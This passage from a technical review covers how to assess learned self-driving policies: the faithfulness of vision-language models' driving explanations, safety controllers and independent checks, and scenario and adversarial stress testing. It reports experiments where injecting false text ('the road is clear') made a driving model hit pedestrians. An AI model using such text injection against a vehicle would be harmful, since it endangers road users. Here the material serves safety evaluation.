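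Manalu and colleagues then edited the text and measured how far the path moved, compared with a harmless paraphrase. They expressed this movement as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the model's cameras. Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text with a different driving decision moved the path by 14% to 19%. For AutoVLA and ORION, such changes of meaning averaged about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler averaged about 16%. So although AutoVLA's text agreed very well with its path, it had little influence on it. Checking agreement alone would have ranked the less faithful of the two models higher.

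Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found the same reversal with ORION. Its text and driving agreed in at least 74% of cases at every distance and in every type of scenario. They took text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The distance the model planned to cover in three seconds shrank by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text affected the path, but not through its meaning.

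### How much influence Alpamayo's text has

The experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 seem to conflict. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues call the model's text strongly causal. Inserting a false report of a car ahead shortened the next two seconds of the plan by 0.39 metres on average, and inserting a call to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the text has very little effect on braking. When they turned a stopped car eight metres ahead from lengthwise to crosswise, the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

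The two teams' measurements are compatible, since both found effects of around 40 centimetres on a single plan. The effect is consistent, which Nguyen, Guo and colleagues were testing for, but far too small to stop a car, which was Cercola and colleagues' concern. It can still build up over a drive. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues repeated the false report at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. They caution that CARLA's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely on text more than it would on real roads. The test with the turned car is also limited, because turning the car changed the image as well as the text.

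Cercola and colleagues also separated what the network detects from what affects its path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. Given one scene with the obstacle and one without, a simple classifier that read Alpamayo's internal visual features would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In a separate test on real recordings, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

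That classifier works much like the part of InterFuser that produces the object density map. Both use the network's internal features to describe the scene, and in both cases a correct description doesn't show whether the planned path depends on it.

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether a model that registers an obstacle and still drives into it is unable to generate a braking path. They gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position, without retraining anything, and the collision rate in the plans fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining collisions all occurred at eight metres, where there was sometimes no room to stop. This model therefore needs a stronger link between what it registers and how it brakes, rather than more training in obstacle recognition. All the obstacles were simulated, so the 58.1% is not an estimate of the model's collision rate on the road.

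### Faithful text brings its own risk

If a model's text influences its driving, an error in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with a statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four. With its own text, the model stopped every time. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car, probably because a car fills more of the image. Assessors of such a model have to treat the text generator as a safety-relevant component and test how often it overlooks things.

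Ordinary training does not reliably improve faithfulness. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo versions before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its text was no better or had become worse. They then trained their own model with a reward for consistency at each step from the scene to the text to the path. On held-out German recordings, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone, but its average path error was about 4% higher.

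Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can compute its path in another way and still produce matching text. Their test on unusual hazards, which they painted into 66 real scenes, also provides only weak evidence. Their model both named the hazard and planned a fitting response in 7.6% of scenes, which they describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the difference is about five scenes against three.

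Text may be more useful as an alarm than as an explanation. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo R1, an earlier version, in eight ways across 1,996 recordings. The path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that the text moved the path, since the disturbance could have changed both, but a change in the text can serve as an alarm without causing the shift. The test is hard to use on the road because it needs a clean copy of each disturbed image, which a car already in fog doesn't have. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the text with the path from the same moment. That check can catch a plan that contradicts its explanation, but not a case where the text and path both fail to account for the same pedestrian.

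## Limiting a learned plan with a safety controller

In InterFuser, a rule-based safety controller sets the car's speed using a map of nearby objects, to help prevent crashes. Shao and colleagues published the controller's equations, so an assessor can work out what it would do in a given situation and which situations it cannot handle.

### From the map to a speed

The controller first turns the object density map into a list of objects, using probability thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5. It doubles the size of pedestrians and cyclists for extra clearance. A tracker then follows each object from frame to frame and forecasts its position by extending a moving average of its recent motion. It therefore predicts that a pedestrian who has been standing at the kerb will stay there, even if she is about to step out.

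Next, the controller calculates how far the car could travel along its planned path without touching an object, both in the next half-second and in the next full second. It subtracts a margin of 2 metres from each figure to get the safe distances $s_1$ and $s_2$. A linear program, which finds the best value that satisfies a set of linear conditions, then picks the highest speed for the next step:

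$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & v_1 \\
\text{subject to } & (v_0+v_1)T \le s_1 \\
& (v_0+v_1)T+(v_1+v_2)T \le s_2 \\
& |v_1-v_0|\,T \le a_{\max}, \quad |v_2-v_1|\,T \le a_{\max} \\
& 0 \le v_1, v_2 \le v_{\max}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $v_0$ is the current speed, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds after one and two steps, and $T$ is 0.5 seconds. The limit $a_{\max}$ is 1 and the top speed $v_{\max}$ is 6.5 metres per second. The program includes $v_2$ so that the car can still slow down in time after reaching $v_1$.

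Suppose the car is driving at 5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 10 metres ahead. Both safe distances are then 8 metres, and the speed can change by at most 2 metres per second in each step. The second condition becomes $v_1 + v_2/2 \le 5.5$. The lowest $v_2$ the car can reach is $v_1 - 2$, so $1.5\,v_1 \le 6.5$ and the next speed is about 4.33 metres per second. If the car reaches each target and the program runs again every half-second, the following targets are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.4, and the car comes to rest about 2 metres from the obstacle.

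If the obstacle first appears less than 8 metres ahead, the program has no solution. The strongest braking it allows, to 3 and then 1 metre per second, takes 6 metres in its calculation, and the margin adds 2. But a real car braking hard on a dry road needs less than 2 metres to stop from this speed, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The code therefore needs a fallback, such as full braking, for these situations, where a controller matters most, but the published description doesn't include one.

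The printed equations also contain two oddities. The distance covered in a step is normally the average speed multiplied by the time, or $(v_0+v_1)T/2$, but the program uses twice that. With the usual formula, the car in the example could speed up to 6.5 metres per second, so this possible slip accounts for much of the controller's caution. The acceleration limit multiplies a change in speed by a time, which gives a distance instead of an acceleration. As printed, it allows braking at 4 metres per second squared. If Shao and colleagues meant 1 metre per second squared, the program has no solution even at 10 metres. An assessor should test the code, because the equations may not match it.

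The controller doesn't check the steering, which follows the average heading of the first two waypoints. If the planned path leads into an oncoming car, the controller can slow the vehicle but can't steer it back. It won't slow the vehicle for a path that leads over a kerb, because the map contains road users but not road edges.

### The measured effect

Shao and colleagues removed the safety controller and drove the car using only the waypoints. They ran this test on Town05 Long, the ten routes they used to compare sensors.

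| | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 43.9 ± 4.7 | 51.6 ± 3.4 |
| Route completion | 96.3% ± 5.2 | 88.9% ± 2.5 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Pedestrian collisions per km | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0 ± 0 |
| Static collisions per km | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

The controller raised the driving score by almost eight points and lowered route completion by seven. Red-light violations fell most clearly, probably more because of the separate rule that stops the car at any light that isn't green than because of the linear program. The spreads for vehicle collisions overlap so much that the table provides little evidence that the controller prevents them. The zero for pedestrian collisions is also weak evidence, because the routes total only 10 to 20 kilometres. At the rate listed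 without the controller, one pass over them would produce less than half a pedestrian collision on average.

The comparison also changes more than the presence of a safety check. With the controller, the linear program always sets the speed to the highest value its constraints allow, rather than capping a speed proposed by the network.

Shao and colleagues also tried a more cautious setting, with a margin of 3 metres and a top speed of about 4.3 metres per second. The driving score and infraction score rose, but route completion fell. They changed both values together, so the result doesn't show whether the longer margin or the lower speed helped. The benchmark didn't penalise slow driving, which favours cautious settings like this one.

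### When the plan and the check share a fault

If InterFuser's network fails to detect a pedestrian crossing ahead, its waypoints can lead straight through her, and her cell on the map is empty. The linear program then has no obstacle to account for, so the controller, working as designed, accelerates the car towards 6.5 metres per second. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a function and its backup. Missed objects account for 45% of InterFuser's failures.

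A controller that uses the network's own map can still help when the map is right but the plan is wrong. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, registered obstacles in its internal features but still planned to drive into many of them. A rule that braked for obstacles registered in those features would address that fault.

An invented example shows how much it matters that a safety check's errors are independent of the policy's. A policy misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate detector misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. If the check uses the policy's own map, it misses every pedestrian that the policy misses, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. If both struggle in heavy rain, so that the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians that the policy misses, the rate is about one in 3,300. An assessor therefore has to measure how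 often the detector fails on the cases that the policy gets wrong, because multiplying miss rates from separate tests assumes that the errors are unrelated.

An assessor can also test directly for a shared fault by deleting a pedestrian from the network's outputs in a simulator while leaving her in the scene. If the car no longer stops, the safety controller depends on the network it is supposed to check.

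### Checks with their own evidence

Several designs make the check less dependent on the policy. They differ in what they guarantee.

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate LiDAR obstacle detector | The car stops for every obstacle that is tall enough for its distance | The LiDAR and brakes meet their specifications, and the car stays below a calculated speed |
| Verified fallback | Every executed action satisfies the stated safety constraints | The verification is correct, and a safe action is available at every step |
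| Safe-distance rule | The car never runs into the back of the car ahead | Measured distances and speeds are correct, the car responds and brakes as specified, and the car ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed |
| Uncertainty or anomaly monitor | None | The warning signal rises when the policy is wrong |

*Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a separate detector that runs alongside the learned driving software and applies a classical, non-learned algorithm to the LiDAR points. If the detector finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed and there is a risk of collision, it abandons the trip and stops the car. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the settings.

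This condition limits the car's speed. If $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.1 metres, a half-metre-high obstacle is certain to be detected within 20 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 43 kilometres per hour. For an object 20 centimetres high, the detection distance falls to 5 metres and the speed to 18 kilometres per hour. A developer who wants a guarantee for small debris has to keep the car slow or use a better sensor. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will go next.

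Stopping completely is a crude response to an unsafe plan. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer instead sends the violated constraint back to the learned software and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes verification, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car takes the safety layer's own action. Bansal and colleagues prove that the selected action always satisfies the constraints, whatever the learned software proposes.

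The proof assumes that the car starts in a state where the fallback has a safe action, and that each such action leads to another such state. InterFuser's linear program does not guarantee this, since an obstacle can appear 7 metres away and leave it without a solution. No fallback can guarantee it in every situation, because a child can run out from behind a van too close for any car to stop. An argument for approval can use the theorem only with evidence that its assumptions hold in the intended operational design domain.

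Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use one output of the learned software, the lane boundaries, to help it ignore obstacles outside the car's path. Safety standards normally prohibit this, but the researchers argue that it can be acceptable when lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. In an end-to-end network, the two outputs often come from the same shared layers, so a single fault could corrupt both. An assessor would have to examine that case separately.

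The fallback can also be a full planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) goes further by replacing the learned planner with complete textbook planners. This removes the unverified planning decision, but a textbook planner still needs the positions of other cars.

### Distance rules with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

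For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

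If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, and the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a half-second response time and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8, the safe gap is 14.1 metres. If the rule assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 5, the gap is only 10.4 metres. A front car that then brakes at 8 breaks this assumption, and the cars may collide even though the rear car followed the rule. A rule that allows for unlimited braking has to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

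The proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must start braking within $\rho$ and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that the cars don't collide in the meantime, and the argument then repeats. The car works out a separate limit for each other road user and obeys the tightest one, so it doesn't have to analyse every combination of road users.

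*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, to check the proof for motion along the lane. It also turned the model into executable code in a way that preserves the proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, puts such rules in assume-guarantee form, which guarantees no collisions only if the stated assumptions about other road users hold.

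RSS is meant to keep the car from ever causing an accident. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent its neighbours from hitting it. The rules also depend on correct positions and speeds for other road users. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the car can still hit her even if RSS is implemented perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object.

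### Monitors that warn without a guarantee

A monitor estimates whether the car is in danger, for example because the scene is unlike the training data or the policy's plan has high uncertainty. Such monitors can cover hazards that nobody has written a rule for. Bansal and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates provide no deterministic guarantee, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

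False alarms are the practical difficulty. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor that classifies a network's internal features as safe or unsafe. During 30 minutes of ordinary driving in CARLA, the monitor raised a false alarm on 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes. A filter that ignores brief fluctuations reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Such a filter can delay real alarms, so an assessor should ask for the detection delay as well as the false-alarm rate.

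A monitor can also adjust a separate safety filter instead of stopping the car. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the policy's confidence falls. In preliminary tests with small-scale racing cars, this method matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest fixed filter in unfamiliar ones. It works only if confidence falls when the policy starts making mistakes.

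### A rule-based guard on TransFuser v6

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added a rule-based guard to TransFuser v6 without retraining it. Five rules limit the throttle, brake and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the speed. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest permitted one.

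The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance and considers only objects in a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every parked vehicle. It relies on the network's own object detections, with speeds from radar, and separately on radar alone, which triggers braking for any solid object in the corridor. In one test, the policy mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, and the safety controller stopped the car.

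The radar channel makes the guard less dependent on the network than InterFuser's controller is, but the guard still derives its corridor from the policy's waypoints. When those waypoints swerve around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor and lets the manoeuvre proceed, so it checks a badly planned swerve less strictly.

The main test used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that stages each hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

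| Test | Measure | TransFuser v6 | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 94.5 | 89 |

With the guard, pedestrian collisions occurred on 3.0% of routes, down from 6.3%, and collisions with fixed scenery on 7.7%, down from 15.0%. Vehicle collisions fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, a difference of only about four runs in 300 that could be chance. The Fail2Drive figures without the guard come from the public leaderboard rather than a new run on the same computers, so small differences may have causes other than the guard.

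The safety controller also caused delays. The share of routes with a penalty for slow driving rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and time-outs rose by five to eight percentage points. This explains why the driving score for unfamiliar hazards barely changed while the success rate rose by more than ten points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fault the score for treating a cautious stop much like a crash. Their criticism is reasonable, but a car that stops in traffic and stays there is a hazard on a real road.

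The losses on familiar routes are the best available measure of unnecessary interventions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues claim that the guard stays inactive when the policy is right, but a drop of more than five points on Bench2Drive contradicts this. They also report success rates of 99.0% and 94.8% on that benchmark. These rates can't follow its usual definition, because the driving scores would then be at least as high as the success rates.

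The guard can't generate a new path, so when the policy plans to drive into the oncoming lane, the guard can only stop the car and wait for the time-out. *DriveSafer* (2026) generates alternative paths from the road map when the first plan leaves the drivable area, and trains the network with extra penalties for unsafe plans. It scored zero on 340 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, compared with 653 for the policy it builds on. A replacement path needs its own check, because a correction that avoids other cars can send the plan over the road edge, as UniAD's optional correction step often did.

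### What manufacturers disclose

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe a second system that checks or backs up the learned driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that an "independent onboard validation layer" checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, a view that serves Waymo's commercial interests.

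It is unclear how independent the layer is from the model that generates the car's paths. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so a proof for a simple, verified checker doesn't automatically apply to it. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the path-generating model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals to detect pedestrians, it could miss the same pedestrians as the model. An assessor would need to know which sensors, networks and training data the two share.

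NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It claims this provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, which would go further than a check on the final plan. NVIDIA also advocates uncertainty estimates and guardrails in its safety report, but says it is still exploring how to judge the risk of perception failures.

Waymo's two posts don't report how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so needlessly, or how often it misses a dangerous plan. Those rates matter because dangerous plans should be rare, so even occasional needless interventions can outnumber the necessary ones. Suppose a policy produces one dangerous plan in 10,000 kilometres, and the layer catches it but also brakes needlessly once every 100 kilometres. Of 101 interventions, 100 are then unnecessary, and each sudden stop risks a rear-end collision.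 A developer can sort real-world interventions into necessary and needless ones by replaying them in simulation with the layer switched off. Missed dangers are harder to find because the layer doesn't record them, so the developer has to look for them in crashes and near misses.

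## Testing hazards the benchmark leaves out

A CARLA benchmark contains only the hazards its designers thought to include, and most policies have trained on the same types of hazard. A claim that a policy is safe on London streets also covers roadworks, loose dogs and children behind parked vans, whether or not the benchmark includes them. An assessor therefore has to write new tests and work out how far the simulated results apply to real roads.

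### From operating conditions to test scenarios

The first place to look for hazards is the description of the operational design domain, which lists the road layouts, speeds, weather and road users that the car will meet. Crash records show which situations injure people there. Traffic rules and official guidelines add situations, such as a temporary lane closure, that every driver has to handle even if they seldom cause crashes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers have also rebuilt real crashes in simulation and compared the results with the original crashes.

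The assessor then gives each hazard adjustable parameters. A child who runs out from behind a parked van, for example, can be tested at three car speeds, three running speeds, four distances at which the child comes into view and three lighting conditions, for a total of 108 runs. Each run is a pass or a fail, and the full set shows where the failures begin. For instance, the policy might pass with 12 metres of warning by day but need 20 at night.

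The assessor has to set pass criteria before the first run, because it is easy to find excuses for a failure afterwards. The criteria can start from the car's stopping distance. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres. If the child comes into view further away than that, the criterion can be no contact. If she appears 6 metres away, this car can't avoid her, but it should slow to about 25 kilometres per hour before hitting her. The assessor may also require the car to pass the van more slowly.

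Developers shouldn't see the scenarios before the test. After they study a failure and retrain the policy, the same scenario can show that the repair worked, but it no longer provides evidence about unseen hazards. The assessor therefore needs a reserve of new scenarios for the next version.

### Roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians

Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, tested two policies on 100 new CARLA routes without retraining them. The policies were SimLingo, which uses only cameras, and the version of TransFuser v6 with the smaller image network. Seventy-five routes lead through work zones, with merges, detours, forks and exits modelled on a state transport authority's guidelines. Ten involve jaywalking, and the other 15 involve pedestrians who are hidden until late, such as a child behind a stopped bus or a worker behind a construction vehicle.

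TransFuser v6's driving score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. Both policies had trained in the test towns, so unfamiliar streets can't explain the drops.

| Hazard | Routes | TransFuser v6: driving score | TransFuser v6: routes with a collision | SimLingo: driving score | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
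| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden pedestrians | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

The pedestrian groups are too small to rank the policies. On the jaywalking routes, one policy had seven collisions and the other had five, and the 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten is 35% to 93%. Collision counts also don't show how often a policy got stuck, which happened to TransFuser v6 on 33 of the 100 routes and to SimLingo on 19.

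Weather affected the two policies differently. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 stormy-night routes and 10 of the other 67. TransFuser v6, which also has LiDAR and radar, hit them on 7 of the stormy-night routes and 19 of the others. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra sensors. That is plausible, although the policies also differ in their networks and training.

In one stormy-night scene, both policies hit a child running across the road. TransFuser v6 had the child in camera view for 1.2 seconds before impact. The car braked, then sped up again and struck the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and struck the child at 35.9 km/h.

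A rough calculation suggests that these two failures are different. If each car was travelling at about its impact speed, the child came into view roughly 7 metres ahead of TransFuser v6 and 6.5 metres ahead of SimLingo. With a half-second response and wet-road braking at 5 metres per second squared, TransFuser v6 needed about 6 metres to stop and might just have stopped in time. SimLingo needed about 15 metres. It approached too fast, and by the time the child was visible, braking could only have made the impact less severe.

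The ordinary driving score is the same whether a car braked hard before a collision or never braked. Sahu and colleagues therefore multiply a route's score by 0.8 for each collision without any deceleration in the preceding 20 frames. A completed route with one pedestrian collision then scores 40 instead of 50 if the car didn't brake. Their SafeDriving Score also penalises hitting work-zone objects and drifting out of the lane, and they multiply the average by a comfort score.

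TransFuser v6 got 11.85 on this measure and SimLingo 15.27, but most of the reduction comes from the comfort score, which penalizes jerky driving. Before the final multiplication by that score, they had 36.88 and 37.58. The new safety penalties lowered each policy's result by only three or four points.

The published figures also conflict. SimLingo reportedly succeeded on 80% of the hidden-pedestrian routes and collided on 40% of them, which adds up to more than 100%. Its overall success rate of 48% is higher than its driving score of 41, which is impossible if each successful route scores 100. A slow-driving penalty in the driving score could explain the second conflict but not the first. If the score includes such a penalty, part of the fall from 94.70 comes from a change in the scoring rules.

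Sahu and colleagues deliberately made the scenes hard and do not report checking whether a careful driver could get through them. Their results are enough to reject a claim that TransFuser v6 handles work zones reliably, but are a poor basis for estimating how much worse it is than a competent human.

### Changing one thing at a time

Safe2Drive's routes differ from Bench2Drive's in many ways at once, so the drop in score has no single cause. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates the effect of unfamiliar hazards with 100 matched pairs of routes, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also used to test their guard. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one changes the standard CARLA hazard, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or turning a parked car sideways. The pairs cover 17 types of changed scenario.

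Seven learned policies drove every route three times. On average, their success rates were 22.8% lower in relative terms on the changed routes. TransFuser++ fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, and TransFuser v6 without the guard fell from 93.3% to 70.7%.

A rule-based expert succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be completed. But the expert reads the simulator's true state, so its success doesn't prove that a driver relying on cameras could have done the same, especially when something hides the hazard.

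Some failures show which cues the policies relied on. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the true positions of objects, depended on the traffic cones instead. Removing them cut its combined score from 100 to zero, even though the construction sign was still in the road. In other scenes, an unfamiliar obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the network didn't detect it and the car drove into it.

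The policies did worst when a scene required unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. SimLingo collided in 87% of scenes where pedestrians walked along its lane. The policies did much better when they had to slow down for an unfamiliar object ahead, and the combined score fell by an average of 7.2% across the four strongest. Two of these four reacted more often to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. This matters because most operational design domains include low, compact animals such as dogs.

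New surroundings alone can be less of a problem than new hazards. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), pretrained end-to-end policies drove about as well in unseen scenes as in familiar ones, while two simpler planners did much worse in the unseen scenes. A policy that passes a test in a new town therefore still needs to be tested with new hazards.

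Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but the code is public, so compliance depends on the developers' honesty. An assessor can use the published tools to build a private set of scenarios.

### Braking for a pedestrian the cameras cannot see

One cause of late braking is the training data. When a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van, PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert for CARLA, detects her from simulator data and by default slows down while the van still hides her. The policy is trained to copy this slowing from a camera image that shows only the van and an empty road.

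Suppose the training data contain 100 approaches to similar vans, and in five of them a pedestrian is hidden behind the van. The expert slows down in those five, but nothing in the images distinguishes them from the other 95. The network does best in training by predicting normal speed, or very slightly less, for all 100.

By the time the pedestrian steps out in the recordings, the expert has already slowed down, so the network also never learns to brake from full speed for someone directly in front. The policy arrives at full speed and meets a situation outside its training data, which is the covariate shift problem again.

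Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about four metres from a clearly visible pedestrian. Policies trained on the new recordings had roughly a quarter as many pedestrian collisions. The expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change, so the improvement probably came from recordings in which the pedestrian was visible when the expert braked. The problem remained at night. In one failure, the headlights revealed a pedestrian only a few frames before the collision, when the original expert would already have been braking.

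Nguyen and colleagues extended this approach for TransFuser v6. Their expert ignores road users that the policy's sensors can't detect. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, which a policy can learn to do because darkness and rain are visible.

The same principle could apply to hidden pedestrians. An expert that slowed beside every van or bus large enough to hide someone would teach the policy to slow in response to something its cameras can see. If the expert reacts only when the pedestrian appears, the policy learns quick braking but not this caution. That may be one reason TransFuser v6 collided on nine of Safe2Drive's 15 hidden-pedestrian routes, though nobody has tested this explanation.

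### Searching for failures automatically

People who write scenarios tend to think of the same hazards as the people who wrote the benchmark. An automated search can try combinations that neither group considered. One such method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable way to make a system fail:

1. The assessor chooses what the search may change, such as when a pedestrian sets off, how hard the car ahead brakes or how noisy the sensors are, and gives each a probability distribution.
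2. The program picks a value for each of these at every step and runs the simulation.
3. It scores the run. A crash earns more than a near miss, and a probable crash earns more than an improbable one.
4. A learning algorithm uses the scores to choose the next values, and the cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out.
5. The assessor replays the crashes, groups those with the same cause and discards the implausible ones.

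The score in step 3 can take this form:

$$R = \sum_t \log p(x_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a crash} \\ M + d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the set of values chosen at step $t$, $p(x_t)$ is their probability, $d$ is the smallest distance between the car and the other road user, and $M$ is a large constant. The distance guides the search towards a crash before it has found one. If the choices at different steps are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so more probable crashes score higher.

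The result depends heavily on the distributions. If the assessor assumes that walking speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.2, a crash with a pedestrian at 1.6 metres per second counts as about 26 billion times as likely as one at 2.8. The search would then almost never report a crash with a running child, even though 2.8 metres per second is a gentle jog and children run across roads.

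A related method, adversarial traffic, searches for paths another vehicle could take that would endanger the tested car. *HUGSIM* (2024) introduced a simulator that uses an "attack cost" to choose such paths for aggressive drivers, along with a benchmark of more than 300 scenarios. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven driving models on 436 HUGSIM scenarios. The top three had overall scores between 0.457 and 0.461 out of 1, too close to separate. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how many failures the aggressive drivers caused.

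In its original form, the driver-assistance system openpilot had the best collision score of any model, 0.819, but it completed only 22% of the route on average because it often stalled. A search that rewards only crashes would miss this weakness, so the assessor should include stalled cars in the search.

### What a search can disprove

Suppose a developer claims that, below 30 kilometres per hour, a policy never hits a pedestrian who has been visible for at least 20 metres. One valid, repeatable crash under those conditions disproves the claim, however unusual the scene.

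A developer who promises fewer than one injury collision per two million kilometres accepts that some will happen. A single crash in simulation therefore cannot disprove the promise without an estimate of how often the same situation occurs on real roads.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence for either claim. Eight parameters with ten values each make 100 million combinations. If the policy fails in one of every million, 10,000 random runs have a 1% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance would take about three million runs.

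A guided search can do much better when near misses lead gradually to crashes, but learned policies don't always fail that way. PlanT 2.0 handled the construction site perfectly with cones and failed completely without them, so moving the cones slightly might not have revealed that removing them was dangerous. An assessor can test the search by adding a known fault to the policy, such as failing to react to white vans after dark, and measuring how long the search takes to find it.

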